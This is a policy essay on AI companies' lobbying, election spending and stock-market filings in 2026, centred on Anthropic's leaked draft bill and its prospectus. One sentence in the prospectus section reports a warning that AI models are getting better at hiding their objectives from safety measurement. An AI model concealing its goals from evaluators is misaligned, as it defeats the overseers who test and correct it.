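The fairest comparison for the draft is Anthropic's public proposal of June 2026, since Cimino called the draft a translation of it. In the framework that accompanied Amodei's essay, the company wanted authority to block dangerous models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". It also wanted governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators. The draft contains no such standards, and by September a bill in Congress offered a stronger power to block.

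On paper, OpenAI would give the government no veto over a release, while Anthropic would let it ask a judge for one. That is a smaller difference than Khan described at the time, when comparing Anthropic's framework with OpenAI's blueprint. Khan called the framework "a sharply different answer" to the question of whether government could stop a release.

Part of the gap existed from the start. Anthropic had said in June that it wanted "concrete safeguards" against misuse of the power and that policymakers could begin with a lighter touch, which suggested that courts would have some role. There was less warning on preemption, because Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its framework.

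The bill's clauses seem to have different explanations. Anthropic had just learned, at some expense, how quickly the Commerce Department could act and how little it had to explain. Requiring a judge is a sensible response to that, and Hashim himself thinks the bill came from a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". Letting evaluators certify themselves is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic could have kept the licenses and had an independent board issue them, which would also have addressed the risk of a hostile administration licensing only its friends. Self-certification mostly benefits the companies under evaluation, and Anthropic was seven weeks from listing its shares.

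### Anthropic's reply

Cimino defended the draft in a long post over the weekend after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the post and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Gold (2026) described the company as on the defensive in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He acknowledged that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. He said the clause was there because some members of Congress will not vote for an AI law that leaves states free to add their own. That is probably true, which makes the clause better evidence of those members' views than of Anthropic's view of the states.

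He defended the judge's role. The power to halt a model is large and needs guarding against abuse, he wrote, though "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared it to how officials deal with urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that the Labor Department can get a temporary court order in those cases without notifying the employer, and that the comparison fails anyway because an ordinary workplace accident does not risk an irreversible loss of control. Mowshowitz would take the model down first and argue later, through a formal procedure that the company could quickly challenge, an approach close to the FRONTIER Act's.

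Mowshowitz acknowledged that officials might abuse such a power, especially by threatening to use it. He still concluded that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. Whether Anthropic's caution is justified depends largely on how often one expects officials to block a model without good reason, and how often one expects them to fail to stop a dangerous one. Since 2023 they have taken one frontier model offline, on evidence that many security experts thought was weak, and no model they failed to stop has caused a catastrophe. That record favors Anthropic's caution, but it is short, and failing to stop a dangerous model would be much worse than wrongly blocking a safe one.

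Cimino wrote that the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz thinks the July break-in at Hugging Face has strengthened the case for lower thresholds. By all public accounts, the damage was far below $1 billion. Under either text, though, officials could treat such an incident as evidence of a larger risk to come, so the thresholds limit officials less than they seem to.

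Amodei's essay of November 30 moved toward the critics' positions, particularly on licensed testers and state laws. Cimino had said in October that the ideas about pacing were too new to draft as legislation, so Amodei may have intended some of these changes all along. But licensing testers had been in the FRONTIER Act since July, and Anthropic's lawyers had left it out.

In December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft. If so, it is poor evidence of what he believes. It is still good evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to ask for, and better evidence of that than his essays are. Chief executives don't read most of what their lawyers write, but this was 37 pages on a subject he had called urgent for three years, and congressional offices had good reason to think it was his.

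### Safety work as an argument against oversight

In written requests, companies often cite their own safety measures as a reason for lighter rules. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge examine this habit in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), which looks at technologies and practices rather than speeches. They describe how a company can use encryption or synthetic data (artificial data that imitates real records) to argue that privacy law does not apply to what it is doing. They also describe how a company can offer its own evaluations, red-teaming (attacks on a model to find its faults) and open releases as a template for regulation, which steers officials toward voluntary standards that the industry controls.

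Yew and Judge's work is interpretive. They show that companies can use safety measures to deflect regulators, but they do not count how often this happens, and the same measure can also protect people. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is an example of both. The company already had its own safety plan, and it asked California to let every company write its own. In 2026, by contrast, Amodei cited his company's tests of Mythos as a reason for government to have more power.

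Under Yew and Judge's argument, the test is whether the company lets someone else judge the measure. Outside evaluators who have access to a model and could lose their license can embarrass the company that hired them. Evaluators who certify themselves are much closer to what Yew and Judge describe, and Anthropic's draft would have written self-certification into federal law.

### How far to trust a document

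These documents are part of a negotiation. A company that wants a moderate rule may ask for a weak one and expect to compromise with legislators, or ask for a stronger one and expect opponents to cut it back. Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. That is to be expected from a company writing for a Republican Congress. Mowshowitz replied that a company's opening text becomes the anchor for everyone else, and he thought it a bad sign that Anthropic would circulate such terms as late as September.

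A bargaining position still shows what a company would accept, because the company has to be prepared for legislators to agree to it. If Congress had passed the leaked draft unchanged, Anthropic could hardly have complained. In a speech, Amodei can call for a power to block models without committing himself to any version of it. A company's request is most informative when it is specific and the bill is advancing, as with SB 1047 in August 2024.

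The public also sees more of some companies' lobbying documents than others'. Submissions to the White House were written for publication, OpenAI's European paper came out because a journalist asked for it, and Anthropic's draft was leaked. Readers can compare that draft with the FRONTIER Act clause by clause, but not with whatever OpenAI, Google or Meta has sent to the same congressional offices. OpenAI, which endorsed parts of the act in September, may look better than Anthropic only because nobody has leaked its suggested amendments.

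## Lobbying reports, campaign money and stock-market filings

American law requires companies to report their lobbying every quarter, political committees to report their donors, and companies that want to sell shares to the public to tell buyers about their risks. False statements in these documents can bring fines, lawsuits or prison, so they are harder to dismiss as empty talk than a speech is. But they leave out much of what a listener would need to check an executive's claims about government.

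### What a lobbying report contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a lobbying firm to register each client and then file a report every quarter. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration*, for example, lists the Washington firm's name, address, House and Senate identification numbers and a starting date of November 1, 2025. A company with lobbyists on its own staff registers itself and reports what it spent.

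The table covers Anthropic's report for April to June 2026. The amount comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and the issues and contacts come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Line on the form | What Anthropic reported | What the law lets a company leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, to the nearest $10,000 | $1.97 million | How much went to each issue |
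| Issues, with any bill numbers | Export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among others | Whether it was for or against, and any wording it offered |
| Government bodies contacted | Both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department, among others | Which members or officials, and what they heard |
| Lobbyists | Their names | Executives who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying |

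The issues line is the least informative. Anthropic had been asking for tighter controls on chip exports since at least March 2025. On June 12, in the same quarter, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's own models. An entry of "export controls" could therefore mean that the company wanted Commerce to use its powers more firmly, less firmly, or both.

A quarterly lobbying report would not have revealed the wording of the draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices, because the company has to name only the subject. Anyone who wants to know the companies' positions has to collect them from letters, interviews and posts. *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, does this for SB 1047 and preemption. It quotes Musk, who wrote that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, but the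 institute found no public position on SB 1047 for at least one company.

### What the companies spent

Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, its first year of lobbying, and its quarterly spending then rose in every quarter through 2025 except the last, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Most of the 2026 figures below come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting.

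| Company | Earlier years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $210,000 in 2023 | $3.53 million in the first half |
| OpenAI | $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 | $2.22 million in the first half |
| Google | Close to its 2026 pace | About $6.5 million in the first half |
| Microsoft | Close to its 2026 pace | About $5 million in the first half |
| Meta | More than $24 million in 2024 | $5.9 million in the third quarter alone |
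| xAI | Small beside the others | Merged into SpaceX, which also lobbies on rockets and satellites |

Meta spent more on lobbying in the third quarter than any other Big Tech company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, describes a spike in lobbying spending across the AI industry that quarter, when companies faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of regulation.

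These totals cover everything a company lobbies on. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, counted nearly $20 million of lobbying by Microsoft from 2023 on in *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, but conceded that it was hard to say how much concerned AI. Google and Meta also lobby on antitrust, privacy and children's safety, so their larger budgets don't show that they care more about AI rules than Anthropic does.

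The sums are small for the companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion from July to September, 45% more than in the previous three months. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, so its lobbying cost less than two cents per $100 of sales. Lobbying spending had more than doubled in a year, but sales had grown much faster.

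Lobbying spending is poor evidence of what an executive thinks of officials. A company that considered Congress incompetent would still lobby it, because an incompetent legislature can pass a law that costs the company money.

### Studies of industry influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers discuss, as a way companies do this. Thirteen named advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The experts mainly feared that the industry would end up with no rules, weak rules or rules that favored some goals too much over others.

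Most of these channels would not appear in a lobbying report. But the study collected opinions in 17 interviews, which can't show how often companies use these channels or how well they work. The interviews also predate the companies' 2026 lobbying and election spending.

Later work has tested the part of the theory that says companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources that commenters cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, although the theory implies that their comments should be full of technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

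Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone give little support to the theory. But they counted citations, and an official may be more impressed by a claim from Google than by a well-sourced letter from a professor. Their "business" category also includes many firms that don't build AI models. A company that can get a meeting at the Commerce Department has less need to make its case in a public comment.

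The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has pointed out that a rule can match a group's preferences without the group having captured the regulator. Likewise, executives' opinions of government can match their companies' interests without being caused by them.

### The election money

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates, and it must name its donors. Some nonprofits can spend on politics without naming their donors, which critics call "dark money". Both sides of the argument over AI rules used both kinds of group in the 2026 midterms.

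| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known backers | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg Brockman of OpenAI, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million |
| Raised | $80.8 million by its super PACs | More than $80 million by its parent nonprofit, as of June |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Wanted | One federal framework in place of state rules | State laws kept unless federal safeguards are adequate |

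The spending figures come from running tallies on the website Citation Needed. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists the gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman. The total for Public First Action, the parent of Public First, is the group's own figure, published in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and Anthropic's gift is public because Anthropic announced it.

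Leading the Future said it would support candidates of either party who wanted a "national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS, a news site, called the phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Anthropic said Public First Action opposed "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station.

The two sides fought directly over New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary and lost. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections. But most of their candidates won. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, with two still to be decided, and Bores was the only one of Public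 First Action's candidates in 11 races to lose. It is hard to judge the effect of the money from these records, because a group that wants friends in Congress will back people who are likely to win anyway.

The Campaign Legal Center, a campaign-finance watchdog, put campaign money from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million by late September in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It wrote that the donors were copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to head off strict oversight. The comparison fits Leading the Future better than Public First, which was spending to support more oversight.

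In a statement on political advocacy, OpenAI wrote that it neither directs Leading the Future nor knows about its operations, and that people should judge its views "by what we say and do publicly". The $25 million Brockman gave the group is still good evidence of what he wanted. In November he and Altman proposed that AI companies agree among themselves to limit how capable their models become. A person who fears powerful AI but dislikes state regulation could sincerely support both the group and the proposal.

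### Whether paying for stricter rules is a sacrifice

Anthropic gave $20 million to help elect people who wanted to regulate it. The company's revenue at the end of 2025 was running at about $9 billion a year, so the gift was roughly one day's sales, an amount that an insincere donor could also have afforded.

The $20 million gift could also have been an investment. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic would be worth 1% more under the rules it prefers than under the rules its opponents prefer. At its February valuation of $380 billion, that is $3.8 billion, so the gift would pay for itself if it raised the chance of those rules by about half a percentage point. If the stricter rules Anthropic prefers would instead make it worth 1% less, the same change in the odds would cost it another $20 million on average. Its total loss would then be about one ten-thousandth of its value.

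The rules Anthropic was protecting, such as California's SB 53, demanded fairly little change from it because it already did most of what they require. They could also bring Anthropic customers who want a careful supplier. The gift may still have been sincere, but a company with no interest in safety could have made it too.

The gift's effect on Anthropic's relations with Washington is a better measure of the sacrifice. Anthropic gave the money in February, the same month the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, and was opposing a White House that wanted to override state laws. An insincere company would probably have avoided that fight. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about surveillance and weapons, so the White House might have been just as hostile without the gift.

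Anthropic's later conduct weakens the signal. It had paid a group to defend state laws until federal safeguards were adequate, but its September draft bill would have limited the states in exchange for federal safeguards that many of its allies considered inadequate.

Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman funded something that plainly suited them as investors, so again, their gifts don't show whether they acted from interest or conviction. Like Anthropic's, the gifts show which rules the donors preferred, but little about whether they thought officials could do the job.

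### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus, called an S-1, on June 1, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and made the S-1 public on October 26. Buyers of the shares can hold the company liable for a serious falsehood or omission in an S-1, even if it was an honest mistake. The chief executive must also sign the document, so Amodei signed the S-1, whereas he says he never read the draft bill.

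Lawyers list almost every danger in a prospectus because a company may be sued for leaving one out, while an unnecessary warning does it little harm. A warning is therefore weak evidence that the company expects the event. Specific facts about lawsuits, spending and plans are stronger evidence.

Anthropic described its risks in unusual detail. Its risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's listing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which the company said was a concern within its own organization (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also warned that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives, which could make their safety harder to measure.

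On politics, Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists what the company feared:

- investigations, and rules that officials enforce against it but not against its rivals
- worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff
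- the return of the Commerce Department's export controls
- an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom

The company did not name Trump or his administration, although Trump had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September. It also told investors that it had backed political groups and expected to continue. This disclosure went slightly against its interest, since some investors would have preferred a promise to keep quiet about politics.

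In these passages, as after the Pentagon's label in February, Anthropic doubted officials' restraint but not their expertise. A company facing lawsuits and a hostile president had good reason to tell investors about those doubts. The passages are also evidence against the idea that Anthropic praised regulation because it trusted the people who would carry it out.

The Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out that companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them, particularly if they sell to the government. Anthropic's warning was more unusual because it traced the danger to the company's own opinions. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, thought Anthropic was right to worry.

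It is less clear how well the filing dealt with a government takeover. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the filing's political risks. But Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, wrote that Anthropic may have left out the risk that the government would seize control for far less than the $1.4 trillion Anthropic hoped its shares would be worth. He noted that the duty to pay fair compensation doesn't limit what the government can take, and that shareholders would probably go to court over the price.

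### The prospectus beside Amodei's essays

Amodei published major essays on September 12, about six weeks before the S-1 became public, and on November 30, about five weeks after. The right-hand column relies partly on Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely and wants stricter safety rules.

| Subject | Amodei's essays | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI "could" pose catastrophic or existential risks |
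| Slowing down | Companies should agree on limits, with the force of law behind them by November | Outside evaluators now; the rest only if the whole industry joins |
| AI that improves AI | Companies should have to wait before using a much better model to build the next | Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this |
| Government power | Officials or licensed testers should be able to block models | Officials may single the company out |

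The essays and the prospectus differ in emphasis because they had different audiences, but they don't strictly contradict each other. A company can want a law that slows everyone down and still race until the law passes. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is far more alarming than "could". Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business.

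Investors who relied on the prospectus would have underestimated how far Anthropic was willing to slow down alone. Within two weeks of the listing, the company announced the delay to its next model and the halt to general releases. On this subject, the chief executive's essays were a better guide to the company's conduct than the prospectus, even though a misleading prospectus carries legal penalties.

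*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objected that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and argued that AI companies should publish a second prospectus for the public. Securities law doesn't require one. A company has to describe a disaster only as far as it would hurt shareholders, so the filing doesn't show how seriously Anthropic takes risks to the public.

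SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the closest comparison to Anthropic. *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (The News International, 2026) contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, which emphasizes its strong relationships with government. That emphasis fits a company that launches rockets for the government. The founders of a new watchdog, Guidelight AI Standards, wrote to SpaceX asking it to tell investors more about AI safety, according to Encode. They acknowledged that SpaceX had agreed to let the White House test its models before release, but considered xAI's record bad enough to warrant scrutiny. If they are right, Anthropic may list more dangers than SpaceX partly because it discloses more, rather than because its business is riskier.

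### Safety warnings before the listings and the midterms

In a September 27 analysis carried by ABC News, the Associated Press offered a commercial explanation for that month's safety warnings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators said OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favor and setting the terms for their own safety rules. The companies needed new capital before going public. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and called for a pause, both companies used his post to present themselves as cautious leaders.

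The timing of the warnings fits the companies' interests, but so would the timing of almost any warning in the second half of 2026, because both companies had filed confidentially in June to list their shares and the midterms were on November 3. Anthropic's June post about the possible benefits of a slowdown came days after its filing, and Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". But Amodei had also warned the Senate in 2023, when no listing was expected, and the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 gave both companies a new reason to worry.

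Anthropic's warnings do not look like an attempt to sell shares. Its prospectus, written for the people buying, listed the dangers less vividly than Amodei had in September, and his strictest proposals came eleven days after the listing. Insiders usually have to wait months before selling their shares, so Anthropic's executives still had reason to care about the price on November 30. A chief executive trying to reassure investors would hardly have announced a delay to the company's next model.

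OpenAI's case is harder to judge because the company was still preparing to list its shares when Altman and Brockman proposed their limits the same day. Its spokesperson pointed the Associated Press to the training pause, but the pause had followed a public break-in.

The midterms explain the change in Amodei's position better than the stock-market listings do. In September, when Republicans held both chambers of Congress, Anthropic's draft allowed the states less room than Amodei asked for in his November essay, after voters had given Democrats control.
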